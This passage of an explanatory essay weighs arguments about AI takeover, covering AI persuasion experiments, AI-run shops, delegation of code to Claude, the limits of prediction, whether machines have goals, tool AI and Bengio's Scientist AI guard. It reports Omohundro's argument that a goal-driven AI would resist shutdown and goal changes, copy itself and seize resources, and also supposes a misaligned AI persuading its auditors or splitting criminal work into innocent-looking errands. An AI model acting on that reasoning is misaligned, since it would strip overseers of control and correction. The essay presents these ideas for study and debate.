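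*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections which reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. Even if the chatbot had moved each of those 17 in every 1,000 voters by the full 13 points, the average across everyone targeted would have risen by only about 0.2 points. The method could still save a campaign money, though that is far from controlling an electorate. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

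Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, and guesses that AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense. Linch also describes an exception. Researchers in Zurich secretly had the model GPT-4o argue in a Reddit forum, where it did better than about 98% of real users, partly by inventing life stories for itself. Nobody had paid those readers to listen, but people go to that forum to have their views challenged, so the AI already had their attention.

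Changing someone's opinion also falls far short of controlling them. In the follow-up survey by Hackenburg and colleagues, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but what changes opinions most may not be what changes behaviour most. Someone who has become more favourable to a tax proposal has not agreed to do anything for the AI that argued for it. Rival campaigns can also use the same models.

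Average results for the public may not show how easily an AI could persuade the people who matter most to its prospects. Control of a particular system may depend on a few employees who decide whether it is safe to release or how much access it gets. They already pay attention to AI because they work with it every day. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI might persuade the people who audit it. None of these experiments tested that, and an auditor with technical knowledge and a professional duty to be suspicious is very different from a survey participant with no stake in the outcome. Requiring several people to approve a decision would also make persuading any one of them less useful.

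### Earning money and hiring people

An AI could influence people without changing their beliefs. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to get people to do something is to make it good for them. An AI that was very good at finding deals that benefit both sides could become influential while telling only the truth. The simplest such deal is a wage. To pay one, an AI needs an income, a way to hold money and people willing to work for it.

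Companies have started testing whether AI can earn an income. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude's instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The shop lost money. According to The Decoder, employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value. In a second phase, newer models had better tools, including software for keeping track of customers, and the business became profitable and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic still thought the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was wide.

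Andon Labs later opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. Its owners gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also mismanaged the work schedule and placed large, unnecessary orders. In August 2026 it decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten a policy it had written, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Schäfer wrote in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that by September the shop was losing money, although the staff were content.

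An AI named Mona has had similar trouble running a café in Stockholm. Most days the café makes fewer than ten sales, and on many of them the AI costs at least as much to run as the café takes in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

Hiring has gone better than trading. Luna easily found people to work for it, and since February 2026 a website named RentAHuman has let AI agents pay people to run physical errands. So lacking a body is only a weak limit on an AI that has money. But Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when Luna decided to dismiss the latecomer, people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

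An AI cannot sign a lease or employ anyone in its own name, because the law does not treat it as a person. It could hold cryptocurrency without a bank account, but landlords, suppliers and tax offices mostly want to deal with somebody they can sue. So its business normally depends on a person or company that holds the bank account and can close it. A willing partner would remove this obstacle, and a profitable AI would probably find one.

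These shops are also a limited test. Small retailers have thin margins, and many run by people fail too. The improvement between the two phases of Project Vend suggests that poor results in one year are weak evidence about the next. Scale is a bigger problem for an AI seeking power. With $100,000 it can pay two shop assistants for a while, but governments and large companies spend billions. People paid to run errands also tend to stop or report the job when it looks criminal. An AI might split a job into errands that each look innocent, but each additional helper might tell someone about the work.

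### Inventing things

An AI with a valuable invention would have something to trade. A recent proof shows how far AI has come at the thinking part of invention. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude and guided the approach, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

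In the same month, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and credited the main ideas to an OpenAI model. Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post about the paper that such use of AI had become standard in the field.

A computer can check a proof, and an algorithm runs on existing machines, so neither needs a laboratory or a factory. Most inventions that would give their owner power over other people, such as a better battery or a new drug, have to work outside a computer, and no program can certify in a day that a drug is safe. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can have original ideas and follow a long argument without error, but they don't show how well it could troubleshoot a chemical plant, where a valve may stick or a supplier may send the wrong steel.

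Inventors also don't automatically gain influence. Trevithick, the steam-engine inventor, died poor, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis gave Claude no power over anyone. To gain influence from an invention, an AI would have to keep it secret, own it, or at least have some say in how people use it. Its developer is much better placed to do that.

### Being handed authority

People may give an AI influence even if it hasn't tried to seize any. If power comes mostly from authority and trust, as Dwarkesh Patel argues, this could matter more than any clever plot by the AI. It only requires that the AI do useful work more cheaply than people and that somebody let it do that work.

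Anthropic has given much of its coding and research work to Claude. In a securities filing of October 2026, covered by Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, the company said each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

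Both sets of figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and the research estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. Writing code is also different from deciding what to build, and even the work that Claude led took place under human supervision. But people cannot supervise this much code the way they used to. An engineer who needed ten minutes in 2024 to read a day's code would need seven and a half hours to read 45 times as much. Instead, people have to sample the work, rely on automatic tests or ask another AI to review it.

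Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found reasons not to delegate so much. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a concern if AI is going to review work done by AI.

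Anthropic's and Epoch's findings are more compatible than they seem. An engineer can find it worthwhile to delegate most of the typing to a model that no one would hire as a colleague, as long as someone catches its mistakes. The share of work an AI does is therefore a poor measure of its authority. A better measure is what it can do without anyone's approval, such as spending money, changing its own access rights or putting code into use. Luna, for example, could decide to dismiss an employee but could not carry out the dismissal alone.

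People can withdraw the authority they grant to software, at least at first. Withdrawing it becomes harder once other work depends on the system and few people remember how to do the job. Banks could hardly go back to paper ledgers next week, however much they disliked their software. Ordinary banking software has no goals beyond its narrow task, so the banks' dependence gives it no power to pursue aims of its own. But an AI with its own goals would benefit from the same reluctance to switch it off.

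### Experiments and factories

In his 2008 essay "Thinkism", Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, coined the word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He was criticizing the idea that a superintelligence would quickly end ageing and disease. Kelly argued that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the body functions just by reading everything published and thinking about it. Someone also has to run experiments, which are limited by how fast cells and patients respond.

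Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, four of thinking and six of waiting for trials. An infinitely fast thinker would still need six years, which is less than twice as fast. This is the strongest part of Kelly's argument, because it does not depend on how intelligent the thinker is. But an AI would need the full six years only if it had to run all the same trials. If it chose drug candidates well enough to need only half the trials, development would take three years.

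Existing data can also contain answers that people haven't found. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. Measuring a single protein can take months or years, so AlphaFold has replaced a great many experiments, but it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. How well this approach works depends on the field. Questions about software can be answered with computing time alone, while finding out what side effects a drug has after five years takes five years.

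In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), the computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that Intel, with tens of thousands of people and huge amounts of computing power, already acted as a kind of superhuman intelligence. It designed better processors and used them to design the next ones, but progress was steady over decades, with no sudden explosion. The comparison is imperfect because Intel's engineers did not become much cleverer from one generation of chips to the next, whereas an AI that improved itself might.

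The need for factories is a stronger constraint, though it would slow the growth of an AI's physical power rather than limit it permanently. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024, although it already knew how to make the chips. An AI that designed a better chip in an afternoon would still have to wait for a factory to be built, unless an existing one could be adapted. Meanwhile, it could look for better ways to use the chips already installed. It also would not need to trick anyone into installing more, because companies are already building data centres as fast as they can.

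### The limits of prediction

A schemer needs to know how a scheme will turn out, and some things are unpredictable for any mind. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts works through an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). Each time the ball hits a round bumper, any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of

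5^12 ≈ 244 million.

Each time a pinball bounces, any error in its predicted position grows about fivefold. An atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre across, so an error of that size grows to about 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, roughly the width of a bumper. To predict where the ball goes next, a machine would have to know the ball's starting position to better than the width of an atom. More intelligence helps very little, because measuring the start five times as precisely lets the machine predict only one more bounce.

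For the same reason, nobody expects useful day-by-day weather forecasts months ahead. Human affairs also involve plenty of chance, although it is much less clear whether societies are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. This makes it hard to believe stories in which a superintelligence foresees its opponents' every move over several years.

But people often control things they cannot predict. A good pinball player doesn't know where the ball will be after 12 bounces, but keeps it in play by watching it and using the flippers at the right moment. Politicians and generals also revise their plans as news comes in. An AI could do the same, perhaps faster than its opponents, who are no better at predicting chaos. Unpredictability does the most damage to plans that cannot be revised, including secret ones that the first visible mistake would expose.

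### How much skill makes up for in chess

Chess players have long evened out games by having the stronger player start without a piece, so chess offers a rough way to measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources. Ratings in chess predict results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

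A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 600 gives 97%. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has also worked on chess programs, estimated how large a lead makes the game even when the stronger player starts without a knight. The final column shows the expected score, calculated with the formula, for the same players with all their pieces.

| Weaker player's rating | Stronger player's rating | Lead that makes up for a knight | Stronger player's score in a normal game |
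|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,100 | 200 | 76% |
| 1,100 | 1,400 | 300 | 85% |
| 1,400 | 1,800 | 400 | 91% |
| 1,800 | 2,400 | 600 | 97% |
| 2,400 | 3,400 | about 1,000 | 99.7% |

Starting without a knight is a handicap worth five times as many rating points against a master as against a beginner. Beginners often lose a piece by accident, so the stronger player soon makes up the difference. A master makes few such mistakes and exchanges pieces whenever possible, because the extra knight matters more when fewer pieces remain. Skill makes up for missing material mainly by exploiting errors, so it helps less against an opponent who makes few of them.

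Games between chess programs and people confirm that the effect is large. In January 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the best players in the world, and started each at a disadvantage, such as a missing pawn. It drew three and won one. A version of the program Leela designed for such games has since beaten many grandmasters while playing without a knight, mostly in fast games, where people have little time to think.

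At some point, though, skill stops helping. If one side has only a king and the other has a king and queen, the side with the queen can force checkmate within ten moves. The best chess program, with only the king, would lose to anyone who has spent an afternoon learning the technique. It couldn't win even if its opponent blundered, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

An AI without a body can fairly be called helpless if it runs on a sealed computer that nobody consults. An AI that writes most of a company's code and has money to spend starts with more ways to influence people, and people can give it further access and resources over time.

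## Whether a machine can have goals

An AI that writes a company's code and has money to spend could do a lot of harm, but only if it acts to bring about some outcome. The goal objection, that machines have no goals of their own, can mean that machines feel no desire, that they have only the goals their makers gave them, or that they do only what their programmers told them to do.

It may well be true that machines feel no desire. But a torpedo feels nothing either, and it still sinks ships.

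A machine that got its goals from people would be safe if its makers meant well and gave it exactly the goal they had in mind. In the Second World War, German submarines fired torpedoes that homed in on the noise of propellers. After firing one, the crew had orders to dive or fall silent, because the torpedo could turn round and home in on them. The torpedo's goal came entirely from its makers, who wanted it to hit enemy ships, but they had built it to steer towards loud propellers, including those of the submarine that fired it.

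The claim about programming could mean only that every step a computer takes follows from its program and its inputs. That is true, but it is also true of computer viruses and disastrous bugs. The claim could also mean that programmers foresee what their programs will do, which would make a machine about as safe as its programmers are careful, but this is false of machines that learn. Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, gives the example of a chess program that plays many fast games against itself and keeps the settings that win. The program may come to assign a high value to certain positions with both rooks on the c-file, and so keep moving its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Training a language model likewise adjusts billions of numbers that no programmer chooses one by one.

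So a lack of goals would make a machine harmless only if the machine had no goals in the behavioural sense, meaning that it did not reliably steer towards any outcome.

### How feedback produces a goal

A thermostat set to 20 degrees works in a loop. It measures the temperature of the room and, if it is below 20, switches the heating on, which changes the temperature it measures next. If somebody opens a window, the room cools and the heating stays on for longer. The thermostat does this without any information about the window, because it responds to the gap between the actual temperature and the set one, whatever the cause. A timer that runs the heating for half of every hour has no such loop, so an open window leaves the room cold. Engineers call the thermostat's loop negative feedback, because the correction always works against the error.

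A homing missile uses the same kind of loop. A sensor in the nose of a heat-seeking missile picks up the hot exhaust of an aircraft. If the missile always pointed straight at the hot spot, it would often end up trailing behind a fast aircraft. Many missiles instead follow a rule called proportional navigation:

turning rate = N × rate at which the direction to the target changes,

where N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If N is 4 and the direction to the target swings left by 2 degrees a second, the missile turns left by 8 degrees a second. It keeps turning until the direction stops changing. Sailors use the same principle: if another ship gets closer but stays on the same bearing, the two are going to collide. When the aircraft swerves, its direction starts to change again and the missile turns to follow.

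The missile turns only in response to its present steering error, although it seems to turn in order to hit the aircraft. Its goal is also narrower than it looks. If the pilot drops burning flares, the missile may follow one, because its feedback loop steers it towards heat and it has no other way to identify an aircraft.

### The torpedo paper and its critics

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that steering of this kind should be called purpose. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper grew out of a wartime attempt by Wiener and Bigelow to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but working on it led Wiener to think about machines that reduce the gap between the current state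 and an intended one.

The paper defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation in time ..." with another object or event. Rosenblueth and his co-authors rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement is not directed at a final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose or fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, has a purpose built into the way it works.

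Rosenblueth and colleagues also ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. They suggested that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can handle. This ranking puts thermostats, cats and people on one scale, and an AI that plans would fit on it too.

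The comparison between machines and animals also led to a medical hypothesis. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, corrects back, overshoots further and finally misses its target. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, lift a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The paper therefore proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

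The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definition was far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) noted that it counts even a motionless object as behaving if the things around it move. Under the definition, a clock that broke down at midnight on New Year's Day would have had a purpose, because it reached a definite correlation in time with another event. Adding a weight to a roulette wheel would also give the wheel a purpose. Taylor also argued that if a goal is a relation to some object in the surroundings, it is hard to say what the goal is when the object isn't there, as when someone searches the house for keys they left on a bus.

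Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that an observer must be able to recognise a purpose from the act, without studying what is inside the object. They also accepted one of the cases Taylor had offered as absurd, and classified objects such as compass needles and weighted roulette wheels as passive but purposeful. Taylor answered that people can identify the goal of a lifeless object only by tacitly bringing in purposes of their own, and that purpose, properly speaking, involves belief and desire.

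The broken clock is the easier case. It stopped at midnight once, by accident, and if someone repaired and restarted it, it would have no tendency to stop there again. We can rule it out by requiring an object to reach its goal reliably and from different starting points. The compass needle still meets this requirement, because it swings back to north whenever someone pushes it.

Taylor's charge that the observer chooses the goal is more serious. A thermostat's goal could be a room at 20 degrees or a sensor at 20 degrees, and in everyday use the two temperatures usually match. But if someone puts a lit candle under the thermostat, the sensor gets warm, the heating goes off and the room gets cold. So the thermostat regulates its sensor, and it regulates the room only as long as the two match. An observer has some freedom in how to describe a goal, but tests like this one greatly reduce it.

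### Searle's objection

In 2014 the philosopher John Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, a book by fellow philosopher Nick Bostrom about the risks of superintelligent computers. Searle argued that there is no danger of such computers rising up, because computers have no motives except those an observer attributes to them.

The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that Searle distinguished things that exist whatever anyone thinks about them, such as mountains and molecules, from things that exist only because people treat them as what they are, such as money and marriage. He put machine computation in the second group. A calculator's circuits change their voltages, but only a conscious being can treat the voltages as numbers. On this view, a computer likewise has motives only in the sense that people describe it as having them. Searle concluded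 that a computer could not set out to destroy humanity of its own accord, since "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations".

Searle thought that a machine with the causal powers of a brain might be conscious, but that running a program was not enough. He compared such a machine to an artificial heart, which pumps blood because it has the same causal powers as a real one, whereas a computer model of a heart pumps none.

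Levine concludes in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that the best computers are no more likely to rebel than tables and chairs, because they want nothing. On this view, if people rewrote a computer's instructions to keep themselves in charge, the computer would not be aware of being subjugated and would not object.

Searle himself supplied most of the answer. He granted that a computer can fly a plane, drive a car or win at chess without being conscious. If an autopilot flies a plane into a mountain, the crash doesn't depend on observers any more than the mountain does. The same is true of the shrinking distance between a missile and an aircraft. So even if a computer's operations count as calculations only because somebody interprets them that way, its steering doesn't depend on interpretation. Hibbard (2014) argues in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your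 Computer Can’t Know"* that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI is in its behaviour.

Häggström also uses another of Searle's concessions, that a program could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Even if such a program had no real desires, something in it would still play the part of desires in producing its behaviour. Häggström calls these z-desires, after the zombies that philosophers imagine behaving like people without being conscious. A human can form a new desire to wipe out humanity, so a program that duplicates human behaviour can form a new z-desire to do so, and it would be just as dangerous.

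Searle's argument works better against the "maliciously motivated superintelligence" he was writing about, since real malice plausibly requires feelings. Levine may also be right that a computer would not resent new instructions, but it could work against them without resentment, just as a thermostat turns on the heating when an open window cools the room. Whether it would do so depends on what it steers towards.

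### Whether the missile reply depends on Dennett

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a long-standing opponent of Searle, held that having a goal is just behaving as someone would predict from that goal. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he described three ways of predicting what something will do. The first is to work it out from the laws of physics. The second is to consider how the thing was designed to work, which is how people know that an alarm clock will ring at seven. The third, the intentional stance, is to assume that it has beliefs and goals and will do whatever makes sense given them. Nobody can predict a chess computer's moves from its voltages, but anyone who knows the rules and assumes that it is trying to win can predict that it will take its opponent's queen if it safely can.

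Assuming a goal makes the chess computer's behavior much easier to predict. The same method can seem to apply to everything, since even a lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett raised this example himself, and answered that crediting the lectern with a desire doesn't help people predict anything they couldn't already predict.

The Future of Life Institute comes very close to Dennett's view when it writes that a goal is the most economical explanation of the missile's behaviour. Dennett claimed that treating some machines as having goals predicts what they will do, and that being predictable in this way is all there is to having a goal, for people as well as machines. Searle rejected the second claim. The Institute's reply to the objection that machines can't have goals needs only the first, or even just the prediction that the missile would follow the aircraft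 whichever way it turned. Searle could accept that prediction, and the danger to the pilot is the same whether or not the missile has a goal.

Predictions of a machine's behavior based on its apparent goal can still be badly wrong. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that looks through a camera and fires a laser at anything blue. Its goal seems to be to rid the world of blue objects. Then it enters a room where a grey projector is producing a blue hologram. A machine with that goal would destroy the projector, but the robot shoots the hologram, to no effect, every time it enters the room.

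This mistake can make an AI seem more or less dangerous than it is. An apparently dangerous goal may be only a crude habit that fails as soon as circumstances change, and an AI that behaves well in every test may be pursuing some other goal that happened to produce good behaviour in those tests.

### Telling an agent from a mechanism

Philosophers have traditionally looked for two signs of goal-directed behaviour. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* calls them plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. The mechanism that keeps the water content of a mammal's blood at about 90% has both. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys and muscles change how quickly they remove water from the blood and add water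 to it.

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from wherever someone releases it and returns there when nudged, so this behaviour isn't enough to show that something has a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent of each other. Bedau answered with a series of more complicated pendulums. In one, a steel bob hangs above a magnet, so gravity and magnetism both pull it back to the centre, but adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal. Bedau concluded that no purely descriptive test will work, because goal-directedness has something to do with what is good.

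Anyone worried about safety can leave open whether a machine truly has goals, because a harmful outcome is just as harmful either way. They need to know how hard the system is to stop. In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings. The filings move towards a magnet, but if someone puts a card in the way, they stay pressed against it. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo looks for a way round or over it. A marble rolling down the inside of a bowl is like the filings, since a small ridge is enough to stop it for good. In this sense, a system is more goal-directed the more kinds of obstacle it can get past.

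*Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a more precise test. It defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse that turns right in a maze because the cheese is usually there passes the test, because it would learn to turn left if an experimenter started putting the cheese on the left. A rock blocking a pipe stops the water, but it fails the test because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

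A falling stone fails this test because it falls the same way whatever it is going to land on. The missile on its own also fails. If a mechanic connected its fins the wrong way round, so that the command to turn left turned it right, its steering rule would stay the same and it would veer further and further from the aircraft. The missile passes only together with the engineers who designed it, since they would have written a different rule for a missile with reversed fins.

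A language model becomes an agent with respect to the world during training, when it moves from predicting existing text to reinforcement learning. While it is learning to predict text, its predictions cannot change that text, and training would produce the same model even if its words had quite different effects on readers. In reinforcement learning, the score depends on what the model's actions bring about. If other actions earned the score, training would produce a model that took those actions.

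A finished model can also pass the test without more training. Suppose a model working on a program learns that a command it was about to use deletes files instead of copying them. A capable model will normally choose another command.

| System | Makes up for disturbances? | Finds a way round obstacles? | Would act differently if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No | No | No |
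| Marble in a bowl | Yes | No | No |
| Homing missile | Yes | Barely | Only if its designers count as part of the system |
| Language model doing a task with software tools | Often | Often | Yes |

So the missile is less of an agent than some software that people already use at work. But it always has the same goal, while a language model's goal may last only as long as its current task. Only experiments can determine whether current models also have goals that carry over from one task to the next.

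### Building AI without goals

If goals make AI dangerous, developers could try to build AI that has none. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this kind of AI in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. He distinguished tools from agents. Google Maps is a tool that works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can look at alternatives or ignore them all. An agent version would take control of the car. Karnofsky suggested that even a very advanced AI could work as a tool, calculating which action would best achieve some aim and explaining the result to a person without taking the action itself.

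An AI that recommends plans for people to approve gives them a chance to say no. This is a real gain, but its value depends on whether they understand what they are approving. Anyone can check a route on a map, but a plan with ten thousand steps is much harder to check, and the explanation of the plan comes from the same AI. Such a tool also searches for whatever action scores highest on the measure its users have chosen. If they chose badly, its top recommendation may be a harmful plan, and people who follow it will carry out the harm.

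Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI tools would become agents. One reason is economic, since a program that trades shares by itself in a thousandth of a second will beat one that has to wait for a person to approve each trade. The other is that a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem will become more capable than one that only receives what people give it.

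Developments since then have mostly matched Branwen's expectations. Within a few years of releasing chatbots that could only answer questions, developers had turned the same kind of model into agents that write and run code. But regulators can resist economic pressure. They still require airlines to fly with two pilots, even though flying with one would save money. Branwen gave good reasons to expect that tool AI won't last if nobody protects it, but did not show that it cannot be built.

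Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has proposed a more detailed design called Scientist AI. One part would propose theories to explain the available data and weight each theory by how well supported it is. Another part would use all of the theories together to answer questions with probabilities. According to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Bengio told an audience in Delhi that the system would understand and predict the world without goals or intentions, and likened it to the laws of physics.

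Bengio wants to use Scientist AI for research, and also as a guard that checks what other AIs are about to do. The guard would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm:

P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true), summed over all the theories.

Suppose the guard gives 99% of the weight to a theory on which the action is harmless and 1% to a theory on which the action has a one in ten chance of killing someone. The probability of harm is then 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If people have set the limit at one in a million, the guard blocks the action, even though its estimate is 99.9% that the action is harmless. A system that acted on its single best theory would have allowed the action.

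Bengio hopes to make AI safe by leaving goals out. In an exchange with him in February 2026, LeCun objected that nothing useful works without an objective. LeCun has long put objectives at the centre of his own designs, and he hopes to make AI safe by building in the right ones. *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) sketches an agent with a component that measures its "happiness", and the agent acts to optimise this measure. Designers would hardwire some of the objective and training would shape the rest.

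LeCun is right if "objective" means the quantity that training maximises. Scientist AI would have one too, since its developers would train it to give accurate probabilities. But an objective of this sort need not give a system a goal in the world. Weather forecasting programs are trained to be accurate and are extremely useful, but they don't act to change the weather. LeCun's remark is more convincing as a point about demand, since many customers want an AI that can do tasks such as booking a flight or fixing a bug, which forecasting alone can't do.

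A system trained only to predict could still acquire a goal by accident. Suppose an AI publishes forecasts of whether banks will fail, and its developers later reward it for the ones that come true. A forecast that a bank will fail can frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which makes the bank fail. Training would then favour forecasts that make themselves come true, and the AI would start to steer events. Kenton's test detects this, because the AI would make different forecasts if depositors ignored them. Its developers could avoid the problem by training it only on events that its forecasts could not have influenced.

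Even with Scientist AI as a guard, the AI it guards still has goals. The guard has to recognise the harm in a capable agent's plan, and it can do that only if at least one of its theories predicts the harm.

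## Whether goals lead to a drive for survival and power

A chess program picks moves that help it win, but it does nothing to stop anyone from closing it. If more advanced AI also worked on its task and let people interrupt it, it would be dangerous mainly when the task was dangerous. The fear that AI will take over depends on the further claim that an AI with an ordinary goal would also try to survive and gain power.

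### The evolution objection

Many scientists find this claim odd because intelligence does not seem to make a being want to rule. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that people who imagine AI takeovers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in humans. He found it telling that few technologists imagine an AI developing "along female lines", good at solving problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

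In the 2018 book extract in Popular Science, he added that natural selection is inherently competitive, so human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. Engineers designing a mind need not include those goals. They could just as easily build something like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry humans.

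In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate. They compared it to horns, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to dominate. Even the simplest organisms have survival instincts because they evolved, they argued, and AI did not. Among other intelligent animals, female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. The males of both species fight over females, which suggested to LeCun and Zador that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

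In the talk published by Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski offers a former roommate as a counterexample. The roommate was the smartest person Cegłowski had ever met, and he spent his days lying around and playing *World of Warcraft*. Cegłowski suggests that an AI might be just as idle, and use its great powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies. He also doubts that a complex mind would have a goal as simple as making paperclips, and thinks such an AI would more likely write poems about them.

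This is a plausible account of where human ambition comes from, and it refutes the view that intelligence by itself produces a lust for power, but few people who worry about AI hold that view. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) replied to the writer Michael Shermer, who had quoted Pinker's passage about alpha males, that writers on AI safety constantly warn against projecting human psychology onto machines. The orthogonality thesis even implies Pinker's main point, that intelligence doesn't bring a love of power.

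The objection rules out only one source of a drive to survive. Animals got theirs from evolution, but a machine that never evolved might still have a reason to survive. People have no instinct to maintain their cars, but they do it because they want to get places.

### Survival as a means

Steve Omohundro's standard example is a robot that wants only to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, Omohundro explained that the robot can play no more chess after someone switches it off. That is a very bad outcome by the robot's own standards, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro remarks that his nine-year-old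 nephew has no trouble following the logic, although some members of his audiences stood up, red in the face, to object.

The same reasoning applies to the robot's goals. Suppose someone wants to reprogram a book-loving AI so that it burns books. The AI can foresee that it would then burn them, so it has a reason to resist the change. Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions. For example, an AI might deliberately make itself want revenge even when taking it would harm the AI, because rivals who knew this would leave it alone.

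This argument works best if the AI maximises expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number representing how much the agent values it, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Omohundro thought that powerful AIs would come to behave this way, because agents with inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend time and money driving in circles. An AI able to modify itself would look for such weaknesses and remove them.

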